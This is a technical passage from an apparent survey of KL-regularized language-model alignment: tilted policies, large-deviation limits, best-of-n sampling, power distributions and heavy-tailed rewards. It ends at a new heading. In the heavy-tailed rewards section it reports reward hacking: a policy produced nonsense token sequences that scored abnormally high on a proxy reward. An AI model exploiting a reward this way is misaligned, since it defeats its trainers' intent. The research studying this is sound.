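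The upper condition is a problem for models that can copy. After a long passage u and the filler "Here is the same passage again:", a capable model repeats u with high probability, but the probability of u on its own falls exponentially with its length n. The ratio P(u ξ u)/P(u)² therefore grows exponentially in n, and no permitted C_n can bound it. A finite context window stops this growth only once the passages are too long to fit in it.

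Applying these theorems to a transformer (the network design behind current language models) would therefore require either a version that holds when the model copies, or a reference policy and a set of prompts for which copying is rare. It would also require avoiding the assumption that the statistics are the same at every position, which is false for a reply with an opening and an ending. The constants must also be small enough at realistic lengths. At 500 tokens, log C_n must be well below 500 times the exponent of interest.

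A more modest approach is to directly measure each mode's reference probability, the growth of its rewards, and the rate at which texts leave it. The truncation test of Li and colleagues could measure this last rate by counting how often a text changes mode when the model rewrites everything after a given token.

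## Which language-model rewards have large-deviation asymptotics at all?

Permanent modes can make large-deviation theorems fail even when the reward is additive. A more basic problem is that many rewards don't grow with the length T. The standard example is a terminal reward within fixed bounds.

### A single score within fixed bounds

Suppose the terminal reward r always lies between m and m + B, whatever the length of the text. Then exp(ηr) lies between exp(ηm) and exp(η(m + B)), and so does its expectation. Hence

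ηm/T ≤ (1/T) log E_ref[ exp(ηr) ] ≤ η(m + B)/T.

Both sides go to zero, so Λ(η) = 0 for every η. This Λ satisfies all the hypotheses of the Gärtner–Ellis theorem, but we can conclude only that r/T is close to zero in a long text.

The total KL stays bounded too. Write K(η) = log E_ref[exp(ηr)]. The expected log-ratio of the tilted policy to the reference policy is

KL(π_η ‖ π_ref) = η E_η[r] − K(η).

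Jensen's inequality gives K(η) ≥ η E_ref[r], so

KL(π_η ‖ π_ref) ≤ η ( E_η[r] − E_ref[r] ) ≤ ηB.

A second bound is better for weak tilts. The first derivative of K is the tilted mean of r and the second is its tilted variance, so the KL divergence has derivative η · Var_η(r). A quantity confined to an interval of width B has a variance of at most B²/4. Integrating from 0 to η gives

KL(π_η ‖ π_ref) = ∫₀^η s · Var_s(r) ds ≤ η²B²/8.

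The quadratic bound is the smaller one when ηB < 8. For a reward between 0 and 1 and η = 5, the total KL is therefore at most 3.1 nats, whether the reply has 50 tokens or 50,000. The KL is largest for a reward that takes only its two extreme values. At η = 5 it reaches 2.42 nats, when the reference policy gets the top score 2.7% of the time, so the bound is fairly tight. By comparison, the chain of plain and flattering tokens had a KL of about 16 nats per 100 tokens at exp(η) = 2.

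Yang et al. and Balasundaram and Rameshwar both set a KL budget of δ nats per token. If the terminal reward is bounded, the KL divergence from any fixed tilt strength stays below this budget once the text is long enough.

For these rewards, the useful limit is large η rather than large T, and the behavior there depends on how much reference probability lies near the best score. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) measures this with one parameter per prompt. It calls the tail heavy if many responses score near the maximum and light if such responses are exponentially rare. Suppose the maximum is 1 and the reference probability of scoring above 1 − ε shrinks like ε^k. For large η, E_ref[exp(ηr)] is then proportional to e^η/η^k, and the total KL grows like k log η, so multiplying η by 10 adds only about k log 10 ≈ 2.3k nats.

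### Pass or fail

Now let the reward be 1 if the text passes a check and 0 if it fails, and let p be the reference policy's pass rate. The KL divergence never decreases as η grows, because its derivative is η times a variance. In the limit, the tilted policy is the reference policy conditioned on passing, whose KL divergence from the reference policy is log(1/p). So at every η,

KL(π_η ‖ π_ref) ≤ log(1/p).

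A pass rate of 1% limits the total KL to 4.6 nats. The same argument works for graded scores, with p as the reference probability of the best score.

Averaged over a 1,000-token solution, 4.6 nats is less than 0.005 nats per token, but nothing forces the text to spread it evenly. The exact h-function determines where it goes, and for a pass/fail reward it has a simple form:

h_t = 1 + (e^η − 1) · P_ref(pass | y_{≤t})

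The next-token rule depends only on the reference policy's probability of passing from each possible continuation, and it doesn't require taking a limit in T. The exact h-transform is therefore the right tool for bounded terminal rewards, and the driven process has no role.

### Many steps that must all succeed

An exponent can come back through p. Suppose a solution consists of N steps, each of which succeeds independently with probability 0.95, and one failed step spoils the answer. Then p = 0.95^N, and log(1/p) grows by 0.051 nats per step. At η = 5, the tilted policy does the following:

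| Steps | Reference pass rate | Tilted pass rate | Total KL | KL of conditioning on a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.93 | 2.11 | 2.56 |
| 100 | 0.0059 | 0.47 | 1.72 | 5.13 |
| 200 | 0.000035 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 10.26 |

The KL divergence from conditioning on a pass grows in proportion to the number of steps N, as in large-deviation theory. The tilted policy at fixed η does not scale this way. The reward multiplies the odds of passing by at most e⁵ ≈ 148, which is more than enough for 50 steps but far too little for 200, and Λ is still zero. To keep the pass rate up, η must grow at least as fast as log(1/p), which is proportional to N.

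Whether real pass rates fall exponentially depends on how errors combine. If the model corrects nine out of ten failed steps, 100 steps succeed with probability 0.61 instead of 0.006. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) studies how the probability of an acceptable output depends on length. It gives a large-deviation bound on the probability that the generated text falls within a suitable tolerance of a target text, in terms of the task's ambiguity and the accumulated generation errors. The accumulated error has an upper bound when tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, as Majumdar assumes for code, and a lower bound when they depend on distant tokens, as in free-form writing. A perfect verifier that checks and corrects the text at intervals reduces this error. These theorems are about a model of generation, so the decay of p on a given task still has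 to be measured.

### Averages, sums and a tilt that grows with length

A reward model might score a reply by the share of its tokens that are flattering, R_T/T, rather than by their number, R_T. Since exp(η · R_T/T) = exp((η/T) · R_T), tilting by the share at strength η is the same as tilting by the count at strength η/T, so this reward changes the policy less as replies get longer. In the two-state chain with η = 5, the total KL is about 0.04 nats at 100 tokens and 0.004 nats at 1,000.

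If η = cT instead, the tilt is that of an additive reward at strength c, and the driven process and the rate function are relevant again. The same scaling works for any continuous, bounded function f of an average S_T that satisfies a large-deviation principle. By a result called Varadhan's lemma,

lim (1/T) log E_ref[ exp(cT · f(S_T)) ] = max over a of { c f(a) − I(a) }.

Fixing β does not scale η in this way, but setting a KL budget per token does so implicitly, because with a score like this one only a tilt that grows with T can use up the budget.

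Additive rewards need no rescaling. They include per-token penalties and step scores summed over a chain of reasoning. Averaging the step scores or taking the lowest one instead gives a bounded terminal reward. A length bonus of c per token is additive even though it doesn't depend on which words the model writes, and it becomes a bounded reward if it is capped.

### Log-probability as an additive reward

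Every language model comes with a natural additive reward, the log-probability of its own text, which is a sum of one term per token. Tilting by this reward multiplies π_ref(y) by π_ref(y)^η. The tilted policy is therefore proportional to π_ref(y)^α with α = 1 + η, which recent papers call the power distribution. It favours texts that the model already considers likely. The growth rate Λ is a known quantity from information theory. The Rényi entropy of order α is

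H_α = (1/(1 − α)) log Σ_y π_ref(y)^α,

and it approaches the ordinary (Shannon) entropy as α goes to 1. Dividing by T and taking the limit gives the Rényi entropy rate. Λ(η) equals −η times this rate at order 1 + η, whenever the limit exists.

For a Markov chain, the tilted matrix has entries P_ij^α. If ρ is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, the Rényi entropy rate is log ρ/(1 − α). *Analytic Formulas for Renyi Entropy of Hidden Markov Models* (2017) extends this to chains that split into separate components. There, ρ is the largest eigenvalue among the components that have positive starting probability, just as Λ was the maximum over modes. For sources with longer memory, *Renyi Entropy Rate of Stationary Ergodic Processes* (2022) approximates the process by Markov chains of growing order. The approximation converges exponentially fast if the memory fades quickly enough, and this requirement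 becomes stricter as α grows.

The reward can also be the log-probability under a different model Q. The matrix entries are then P_ij · Q_ij^(α−1), as in *On the Rényi Cross-Entropy* (2022). Yang and colleagues turn any reward into a log-probability, up to a constant, by normalising exp(r) to a distribution. They express the reward's cumulant generating function as a Rényi cross-entropy.

### Why the power distribution differs from low temperature

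Sampling at temperature 1/α raises each next-token probability to the power α and divides by the sum of the results. When the reward is log-probability, this is the same as the immediate-reward rule. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that it does not sample from the power distribution, again because the sum depends on the earlier tokens.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) illustrates the difference between the power distribution and low-temperature sampling with two-token texts. The text "ab" has weight 0.40, "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each, and "aa" has none. (The weights add up to 0.90, but only their ratios matter.) At α = 2, the power distribution squares the weight of each text before adding, so the first token "a" gets 0.40² = 0.16 and "b" gets 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. It starts with "a" 56% of the time. Low-temperature sampling adds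 the weights for each first token before squaring, so "a" still gets 0.16 but "b" gets 0.50² = 0.25, and it starts with "a" only 39% of the time.

The difference can be large in long texts. In the two-state chain, the token after a flattering one is equally likely to be flattering or not, which makes it harder to predict than the token after a non-flattering one. At α = 2, the driven process lowers the share of flattering tokens from 16.7% to 0.8%, while sampling at temperature 0.5 lowers it only to 2.4%, because it adjusts for how improbable a flattering token is but not for the uncertainty that follows it.

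Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, give a formula for the gap. Relative to low-temperature sampling, the power distribution gives a text an additional weight w with

log w = (1 − α) · Σ_t H_α(next-token distribution at position t).

Texts that pass through many uncertain positions therefore lose weight. Because the sum is itself an additive quantity, the weights that correct low-temperature samples become more uneven as the text grows, and the effective sample size, as a share of the samples drawn, falls exponentially with length. In the two-state chain at α = 2, this share is about 66% at 100 tokens and 1.5% at 1,000.

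### Sampling from it

Karan and Du sample approximately from the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Each step cuts the text at a random token, generates a new ending with the model, and accepts or rejects the result according to the two texts' probabilities. To avoid a poor start, they build the text in blocks and run the algorithm after adding each block. The expected number of generated tokens grows with the square of the text's length. At their settings and an average length of 679 tokens, the method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

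A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), defines a separate power distribution for each length. If we sample a text from one of these distributions and remove its last token, the shortened text does not follow the distribution for its new length, because that distribution lacks the h-function of the removed token. A sampler that uses these distributions as intermediate targets while building up a text must therefore keep correcting its earlier choices.

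Azizi and colleagues do this with many candidates in parallel. They sample each next token at temperature 1/α, and they prove that this is the only choice without lookahead that makes a step's weight independent of the sampled token. They periodically duplicate candidates with high weights and drop those with low ones. They raise α gradually from 1 over the first part of the text so candidates aren't eliminated too early.

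Another approach is to estimate the likelihood of future completions directly from sampled continuations. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) uses these estimates to correct the low-temperature probabilities. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) identify this as the Doob transform.

The table gives the accuracy that Azizi and colleagues measured at α = 4 with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 competition mathematics problems.

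| Method | Accuracy | Time relative to ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 1 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 62.8% | 1.24 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 70.6% | 28.3 |
| Parallel candidates with resampling | 71.5% | 1.61 |

Most of the gain comes from the immediate rule, and looking ahead adds another eight or nine points. Karan and Du report 74.0% for the same model after reinforcement learning on similar problems. On programming problems, their sampler scored 62.2% against the trained model's 56.1%, though the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics.

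These results show that likely texts are more often correct on such problems, but not that log-probability is a good reward in general. Karan and Du found α = 4 better than larger values. Each additional token can only lower the log-probability, so the exact power distribution should tend to favour shorter texts, but the average reply in their samples grew from 600 to 679 tokens. The sampler's approximations may explain this, or the longer solutions may be more predictable token by token.

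### Scores with heavy tails

The bounds at the start of this section need a finite range B. If the reward has no upper bound, E_ref[exp(ηr)] can be infinite, and then no tilted policy exists. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study rewards whose tail probabilities shrink at least as fast as

P_ref(|r| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp( −(t/K)^θ ).

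At θ = 2, tails are at most about as heavy as a Gaussian's, and the expectation is finite for every η. At θ = 1, the expectation may be finite only for η below some threshold. If the upper tail actually decays as slowly as exp(−t^θ) with θ < 1, the expectation is infinite for every positive η.

Limiting the KL divergence also fails to bound the expected reward. A policy can draw a small fraction δ of its texts from the reference policy conditioned on r > t, and the rest from the reference policy itself. The KL divergence is then at most δ log(1/P_ref(r > t)) = δ t^θ, while the expected reward rises by about δt. With δ = ε/t^θ, the KL divergence is at most ε, but the gain is about ε t^(1−θ), which grows without bound as t increases. For θ = ½ and ε = 0.1 nats, drawing one text in a thousand from those with reward above 10,000 raises the average reward by about 10. If the reward is a proxy,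 this gain may have no real value, and Zhang and colleagues call such cases "catastrophic Goodhart".

They propose limiting the Rényi divergence instead, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. For order 2, this divergence is log E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. It stays bounded only if δ is at most roughly the square root of P_ref(r > t), so the gain from extreme scores vanishes. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · max(r(y) − c, 0) for some threshold c, unless the limit is loose enough to allow a policy that produces only top-scoring texts. The weight max(r(y) − c, 0) is never negative, so the h-transform still applies, but exponentials and the scaled cumulant generating function no longer appear.

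To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger one. Common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavy by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. The stronger model's score rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. Part of the difference may come from the strength of the penalty, since the coefficient was 1 in both cases and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. In a second experiment, which is closer to a natural exploit, the policy produced token sequences that looked like nonsense but got abnormally high scores, and the scores developed a heavier upper tail under the KL penalty than under the Rényi ones.

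Every reward on texts of bounded length with a finite vocabulary has finite exponential moments, because there are only finitely many texts and so there is a highest score r_max. The extreme scores still matter if η is large enough. Suppose the reference probability of a score above t is about exp(−√t) up to r_max = 100. The tilt gives scores near t a weight of about exp(ηt − √t), which is large only near the bottom and the top of the range. Below η ≈ 0.1, the policy hardly changes. Above it, most of the probability jumps to the highest scores, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is about 10 nats. With r_max = 10,000, the jump comes at η ≈ 0.01. A heavy tail thus behaves like a rare mode with a large advantage, and a sample from the reference policy would almost certainly contain no text from that mode.

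Heavy tails also change the asymptotics of sums. If the rewards for individual tokens are independent and each has such a tail, the probability that their average over T tokens exceeds its mean by x falls like exp(−(xT)^θ), which is slower than exponential in T. An unusually large total then most likely comes from one very large reward rather than from small increases at many tokens.

### A scaling test

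A researcher can find out which of these cases applies to a given reward from samples of the reference policy. For a weak tilt, the expected reward rises by about η · Var_ref(r), and the total KL is about η² · Var_ref(r)/2. A small gain g therefore costs

KL ≈ g² / (2 · Var_ref(r)).

How the variance grows with length determines the rest. The last column gives the gain per token for sums and the gain in the score itself for the other rewards.

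| Reward | Variance | Total KL at fixed η | KL for a fixed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bounded score that depends on a few features | constant | constant | constant |
| Average over tokens | 1/T | 1/T | grows like T |
| Sum over tokens, text that keeps switching | T | T | grows like T |
| Sum over tokens, permanent modes | T² | levels off | constant |
| Pass/fail, many steps must all succeed | falls exponentially | goes to zero | grows like T |

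The last column shows whether large-deviation asymptotics are useful. Because the rate function is a minimum KL rate, it is positive only if the required KL grows in proportion to T. For the sum with permanent modes, the entry "levels off" assumes that the modes differ only in a constant reward per token, as in the earlier example of a rare mode with a small advantage. If rewards also vary within a mode, the tilt continues to act there and adds a part that grows linearly in T.

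The test could request replies of 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 tokens to the same prompts, draw 500 replies for each prompt and length, and plot the variance of the scores against length on logarithmic axes. With 500 replies, the variance has a standard error of about 6% if the scores are roughly Gaussian. Over this range, the variance stays constant if the slope is 0 and grows 16-fold if the slope is 1. The variance must be computed separately for each prompt, because differences between prompts raise the overall variance but a policy can't exploit them, as it doesn't choose its prompts. Requesting specific lengths is better than relying on natural variation in length, since harder questions tend to get longer answers.

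The variance describes only weak tilts. A reward that applies a saturating function to a sum can look additive near its mean but level off at higher values. To measure the KL for a larger gain, one can weight each sampled reply by exp(ηr) and estimate the tilted mean and K(η) from the weighted sample. This works while the number of samples is much larger than exp(KL), so 1,000 replies are enough for a KL of perhaps 4 nats.

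Dorman and colleagues sample from tilted policies by cutting a text at a random token and rewriting the rest, as Karan and Du do. They then combine samples from several tilt strengths to estimate the unknown normalising constants. They applied the method to an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using two rewards. One is the log-probability of the story, which is a sum over tokens. The other is a readability index that depends on average characters per word and words per sentence, so the tilt strength η would have to grow with the length of the story to have a comparable effect.

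## How close does best-of-n come to the tilted policy in long texts?

Best-of-n sampling draws n texts from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. It requires samples and reward scores, but no training or h-function. Yang and colleagues used large-deviation theory to show that, when tokens are independent, its output approaches the tilted policy as texts get longer, provided that n grows exponentially with length. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to Markov chains.

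### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Give every text a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of reference texts that score lower, and spread tied texts evenly over the ranks they share. The ranks of reference texts are then uniform, and the highest of n such ranks has density n u^(n−1). Its KL divergence from the uniform distribution is

∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) log( n u^(n−1) ) du = log n − (n−1)/n.

Both policies turn a rank into a text by the same rule, and treating two distributions in the same way can't increase their KL divergence. Therefore

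KL(best-of-n ‖ π_ref) ≤ log n − (n−1)/n.

Mroueh gives essentially this proof in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), with exponential variables instead of uniform ones. Many earlier papers had treated the bound as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues disproved the equality in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) with the example of a single fair coin flip, where the true KL never exceeds log 2 but the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also show that if no two texts have the same reward, the formula is too large by at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the most likely text. This error is usually negligible for long replies, but the result doesn't apply when texts tie, which is common with pass-or-fail rewards.

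### Independent tokens

Let δ be the KL budget per token, and choose the tilt strength η so that the tilted policy spends exactly Tδ nats. For independent tokens and additive rewards, Yang and colleagues prove that with n = exp(Tδ),

(1/T) KL(best-of-n ‖ π_η) → 0 as T → ∞.

Their argument has two parts. The token frequencies in the best text converge to those of the tilted policy, so the average rewards agree in the limit. A short lemma then turns similar rewards into similar policies. For any policy ψ,

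KL(ψ ‖ π_η) = KL(ψ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_η ‖ π_ref) + η ( E_η[r] − E_ψ[r] ).

If ψ stays within the KL budget and its expected reward is within ε of the optimum, the right-hand side is at most ηε. The lemma doesn't assume independence or additive rewards.

Best-of-n still differs from the tilted policy in that it makes independent tokens dependent, while tilting keeps them independent. In an example by Yang and colleagues with two-token texts and n = 2, each token has probability 0.334 of being the highest-reward one. The probability that both are is 0.078, compared with 0.112 if they were independent. One high-reward token is often enough for a text to be chosen, so best-of-n selects less strongly on the other.

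A second example has three tokens with reference probabilities 1/5, 3/10 and 1/2, and rewards log(2/3), log(1/9) and log(2/9). With 10-token texts and δ = 0.11, exp(Tδ) is about 3. Yang and colleagues describe the average token frequencies of best-of-3 as remarkably close to those of the tilted policy, but a direct calculation is less favourable:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
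| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Best-of-3 (approximate) | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Tilted policy, 1.1 nats | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Tilted policy, 0.43 nats | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.48 |

Best-of-3 raises the share of the first token only about half as much as the tilted policy does. This is because the KL of best-of-n is at most log n − (n−1)/n, and the limit ignores the second term. For n = 3, the KL budget is log 3 ≈ 1.1 nats, but best-of-3 can use at most 0.43 nats. A tilted policy with this smaller KL matches best-of-3 much better.

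### The proof for Markov chains

Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove the same per-token limit when the tokens form a Markov chain and the reward is a sum over adjacent pairs. They start from the definition of the tilted policy, which gives

KL(best-of-n ‖ π_η) = KL(best-of-n ‖ π_ref) − η E_best[R_T] + log E_ref[ exp(η R_T) ].

When we divide by T, each term on the right has a simple limit or bound. The first is at most δ, because the KL of best-of-n is at most log n = Tδ. The third converges to Λ(η).

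The second term depends on the average reward of the best text. Let a_δ be the average above the mean at which the rate function I equals δ. The probability that any of the n texts exceeds a_δ + ε is at most n times the probability for one text:

n · P(S_T ≥ a_δ + ε) ≈ exp( T [δ − I(a_δ + ε)] )

This goes to zero because I is greater than δ above a_δ. The probability that all n texts fall below a_δ − ε is at most

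exp( −n · P(S_T > a_δ − ε) ) ≈ exp( −exp( T [δ − I(a_δ − ε)] ) ),

which goes to zero even faster, because I is less than δ just below a_δ. So the best average converges to a_δ, and since rewards are bounded, its expectation does too.

The limit of the whole expression is therefore at most δ − η a_δ + Λ(η). Since a_δ = Λ'(η), the earlier formula for the KL rate gives

δ − ηΛ'(η) + Λ(η) = 0.

A KL divergence can't be negative, so the limit is zero. The argument works only if there is a tilt whose KL rate is δ. In the chain of plain and flattering tokens, such a tilt exists only if δ < log 2.

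The result also requires a convex rate function, and permanent modes can make the rate function non-convex. In the earlier example, every token in mode A earns 0.5, and each token in mode B earns 1 with probability 0.4. With δ = 0.03, best-of-n almost always picks a text from mode B with an average reward of about 0.52 per token. The tilted policy with the same KL rate mixes texts from A, which average 0.5, with texts from B that average 0.6. The KL divergence between the two policies stays near 0.013 nats per token however long the texts are.

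### The total divergence can still grow

Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that the divergence between the two policies is vanishingly small, but their theorem shows this only for the divergence per token. For the fair coin with a target of 80% heads, n = exp(Tδ) is about 240 million at 100 flips, and the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilted coin is about 1.1 nats in total, or 0.011 per flip. At 1,000 flips, the total rises to just over 2 nats, while the divergence per flip falls to about 0.002.

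The total divergence grows because the number of heads varies more under the tilted policy than under best-of-n. The tilted coin's number of heads has a standard deviation that grows like √T and equals 4 at 100 flips. At that length, the best of n texts almost always has 77 to 80 heads, and the width of this range hardly changes with length. In this respect best-of-n resembles the reference policy conditioned on a fixed average, and the total divergence grows like ½ log T.

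The same difference refutes a conjecture by Yang and colleagues. They prove that the average reward under the tilted policy satisfies a large-deviation principle with rate function

I(a) − ηa + Λ(η),

and conjecture that best-of-n has the same one. For averages below a_δ, this function is finite, but the probability that the best text falls so low is doubly exponentially small, as in the proof above. At 100 flips, the tilted coin gives at most 70 heads with probability 0.011, while for best-of-n the probability is about e^(−3,800).

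Mroueh offers a bound on the total divergence at finite n, for rewards between −M and M and n = exp(Δ), where Δ is the total KL budget:

KL(best-of-n ‖ π_η) ≤ √(2π) · M η · (e^(2Mη) − 1) · e^(−Δ/2)

A bounded reward gives Δ ≤ 2Mη, so η must grow with Δ. This offsets the decrease in the last factor, and the bound is at least √(2π) · Δ · sinh(Δ/2), which increases with Δ. At Δ = 3 the bound is at least 16 nats, so it doesn't show that the policies are close.

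### Realistic numbers of samples

Later papers often cite the equivalence without its condition on n. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe best-of-n as asymptotically close to the tilted policy under bounded rewards and regularity assumptions. With an additive reward, the condition on n is severe. In the two-state chain at exp(η) = 2, the tilted policy writes about 57 flattering tokens in 100 and has a KL divergence of about 16 nats from the base model, so best-of-n would need roughly ten million samples to match it. The table's last column is an upper limit for any policy with the given KL, including best-of-n.

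| n | Largest possible KL (nats) | Highest average share of flattering tokens in a 100-token text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.40 |
| 10,000,000 | 15.12 | 0.56 |

The 3.17 nats for n = 64 are the total for the whole text, whatever its length. At 1,000 tokens, the ceiling falls from 0.33 to 0.21, close to the reference share of one in six.

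Selecting among shorter pieces of text can avoid the exponential growth in the number of samples. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) compares selecting whole sequences with selecting one symbol at a time, for independent symbols and additive rewards. For example, if heads is rewarded, keeping the better of two draws at each of 100 fair coin flips gives 75% heads on average and takes 200 draws. Selecting among whole 100-flip texts would take several hundred thousand texts for a similar result. Selecting flip by flip works here because the flips are independent. When tokens affect later ones, selecting token by token requires an estimate of the future reward.

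For a terminal reward between 0 and 1, a realistic n can be enough for best-of-n to come close to the tilted policy at any text length. At η = 5, the earlier bound limits the tilted policy's KL divergence from the base model to 3.1 nats, which is about the most that best-of-64 can reach.

If the reward is pass or fail, best-of-n is exactly a tilted policy. It raises the pass rate from p to 1 − (1 − p)^n and leaves the relative probabilities unchanged among passing texts and among failing texts. With p = 0.01 and n = 64, the pass rate becomes 0.47, so η ≈ 4.5. The KL is 1.50 nats, less than half of what the formula gives.

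The earlier example of a rare mode with a small advantage works the same way, because its total reward takes only two values. Best-of-n with about 3,100 samples exactly matches the tilted policy at η = 0.2 in that example, even though the reward is additive and the text has 500 tokens.

### When the two policies are exactly equal

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also ask when best-of-n equals the tilted policy for a single draw, without any limit in length. They assume that independent draws never have equal rewards, which excludes the pass/fail case. Let F be the distribution function of the reward under the reference policy. Best-of-n multiplies the probability density of a text with reward r by n F(r)^(n−1), and tilting multiplies it by exp(ηr)/Z. The two factors agree for all r exactly when log F is a linear function of the reward:

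F(r) = exp( η (r − b) / (n − 1) ) for r ≤ b, and F(r) = 1 above b

So the reward must have a maximum b, and the shortfall b − r must follow an exponential distribution with mean (n − 1)/η. The KL of best-of-n then equals log n − (n−1)/n.

No finite set of texts satisfies this condition exactly. For a uniform reference distribution over d outcomes, with the reward that would give equality in the continuous case, Balasundaram and Rameshwar find a divergence of

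n / (8(n − 2)d²) + O(1/d³), for n ≥ 4.

At n = 10 and d = 100, the leading term is about 0.000016 nats.

For other rewards, the match can be poor because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the texts. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three replies of probability 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.42 nats from the base model, while the tilted policy reaches the same expected reward with 0.21. Best-of-4 makes the middle reply two and a half times as likely as under the base model, although its reward is only slightly better than the worst.

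Best-of-n comes much closer to the tilted policy when the goal depends only on how texts rank. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) compares policies by win rate, the probability of beating a reference text. The best policy at a given KL is then a tilt by rank. If ranks are continuous, the KL of best-of-n is at most 0.024 nats higher than that of the optimal tilt with the same win rate, and only 0.0001 nats higher at n = 64. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, reduce the largest excess to 0.007 nats by drawing n at random, as one plus a Poisson variable.

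Khalaf and colleagues consider the assumption of uniform rewards nearly harmless because one can convert any reward to its rank. This conversion doesn't affect best-of-n, but it changes the tilted policy, so their result gives little information about a policy trained on raw scores.

Soft best-of-n does use the size of the rewards. It draws n texts and returns text i with probability proportional to exp(η r_i). For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

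KL(π_η ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ sinh²(η/2) / n.

At η = 5, the bound is 0.57 nats for n = 64 and 0.04 nats for n = 1,000, regardless of text length. If the reward is a sum of T token rewards, each between 0 and 1, ηT replaces η, and the number of samples needed to keep the bound small again grows exponentially with length.

### Open questions

Yang and colleagues compared best-of-n and the tilted policy on randomly generated reference distributions and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the KL divergence between the two was at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000, and with fewer than 10 outcomes it stayed below 0.5 nats. They left the reason for these results as an open question.

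The condition under which the two policies are exactly equal may partly explain the close match. The reward is the logarithm of a second random distribution. A common way to generate such a distribution is to draw uniform numbers and rescale them to sum to one. The logarithm of a uniform number falls below its maximum by an exponentially distributed amount, which is the condition that makes the policies equal. If the rewards were generated this way, the close match is weak evidence that the policies would also match under learned reward models, whose scores need not have this shape.

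Balasundaram and Rameshwar leave two problems for future work. One is to replace the Markov assumption with a weaker mixing condition, under which distant tokens are nearly independent. The other is to bound the divergence at finite length for arbitrary discrete distributions.

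## At which positions must the tilted policy depart from the reference?

Bounding the terminal reward limits the tilted policy's total KL divergence from the reference, but not where in the text that divergence occurs. Most of it can occur in the opening, in the last line or at a few tokens in between, depending on which tokens affect the chance of a high score.

### The KL at each position

At token t, the log-ratio of the tilted to the reference next-token probability is log h_t − log h_{t−1}. Averaging it over texts from the tilted policy gives the expected KL divergence at that position:

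KL_t = E_η[ log h_t − log h_{t−1} ]

When we add up the positions, every h except the first and last cancels:

Σ_t KL_t = E_η[ log h_T ] − log h_0 = η E_η[r] − log Z(x)

The total KL is therefore the expected rise in log h over the whole text, and each position contributes its share of that rise. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) gives this cancellation as a standard result and identifies each log-ratio with a "soft advantage", η times the amount by which the token raises the soft value.

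*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) applies the identity in reverse. It takes a trained model and defines a reply's reward as β times the log-ratio of the reply's probability under that model to its probability under the reference. For that reward, the log-ratio summed over the first t tokens equals log h_t, so it can be used to score an unfinished reply. But as *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* points out, a reward for the whole reply does not by itself determine how to divide the credit among tokens. The division above is unique only because we have fixed the reference policy and η.

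After a given beginning, the KL at the next token is zero exactly when h is the same after every token that the reference policy might choose. Either the reference policy is certain of the next token, which leaves nothing to reweight, or it is uncertain but all the options have equal prospects. When the options differ only slightly in h, the KL at this token is approximately

Var_ref(h_t | y_{<t}) / (2 h_{t−1}²).

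### The same total in different places

In the earlier two-token example at exp(η) = 11, the tilted policy picks B first with probability 0.28 instead of the reference's 0.10, which contributes 0.13 nats to the KL divergence from the reference. The second token contributes 0.54 nats, because the outcome is still undecided after either first token.

Now suppose the first token determines success. B has reference probability 0.15 and always leads to success, while A always leads to failure. The total depends only on how often the reference policy gets each reward. The overall success rate is still 0.15, so the total is still 0.67 nats, but all of it now comes from the first token, where the tilted policy picks B with probability 0.66.

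For weak tilts, the division follows the variance of the reward. Let m_t be the expected reward given the first t tokens when the reference policy writes the rest, and let

I_t = E_ref[ (m_t − m_{t−1})² ].

The steps of m are uncorrelated, so the I_t add up to the variance of the reward. KL_t is close to η² I_t/2. In the original two-token example, the first token accounts for 0.0225 of a total variance of 0.1275, or 18%. At exp(η) = 11, it accounts for 19% of the KL.

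The KL can also be spread almost evenly across the steps. In the earlier example of a 50-step solution that a single failed step spoils, the total KL at η = 5 is 2.11 nats. The first step contributes 0.037 nats, and the contribution per step rises slowly to 0.046 nats at the last.

### Forking tokens

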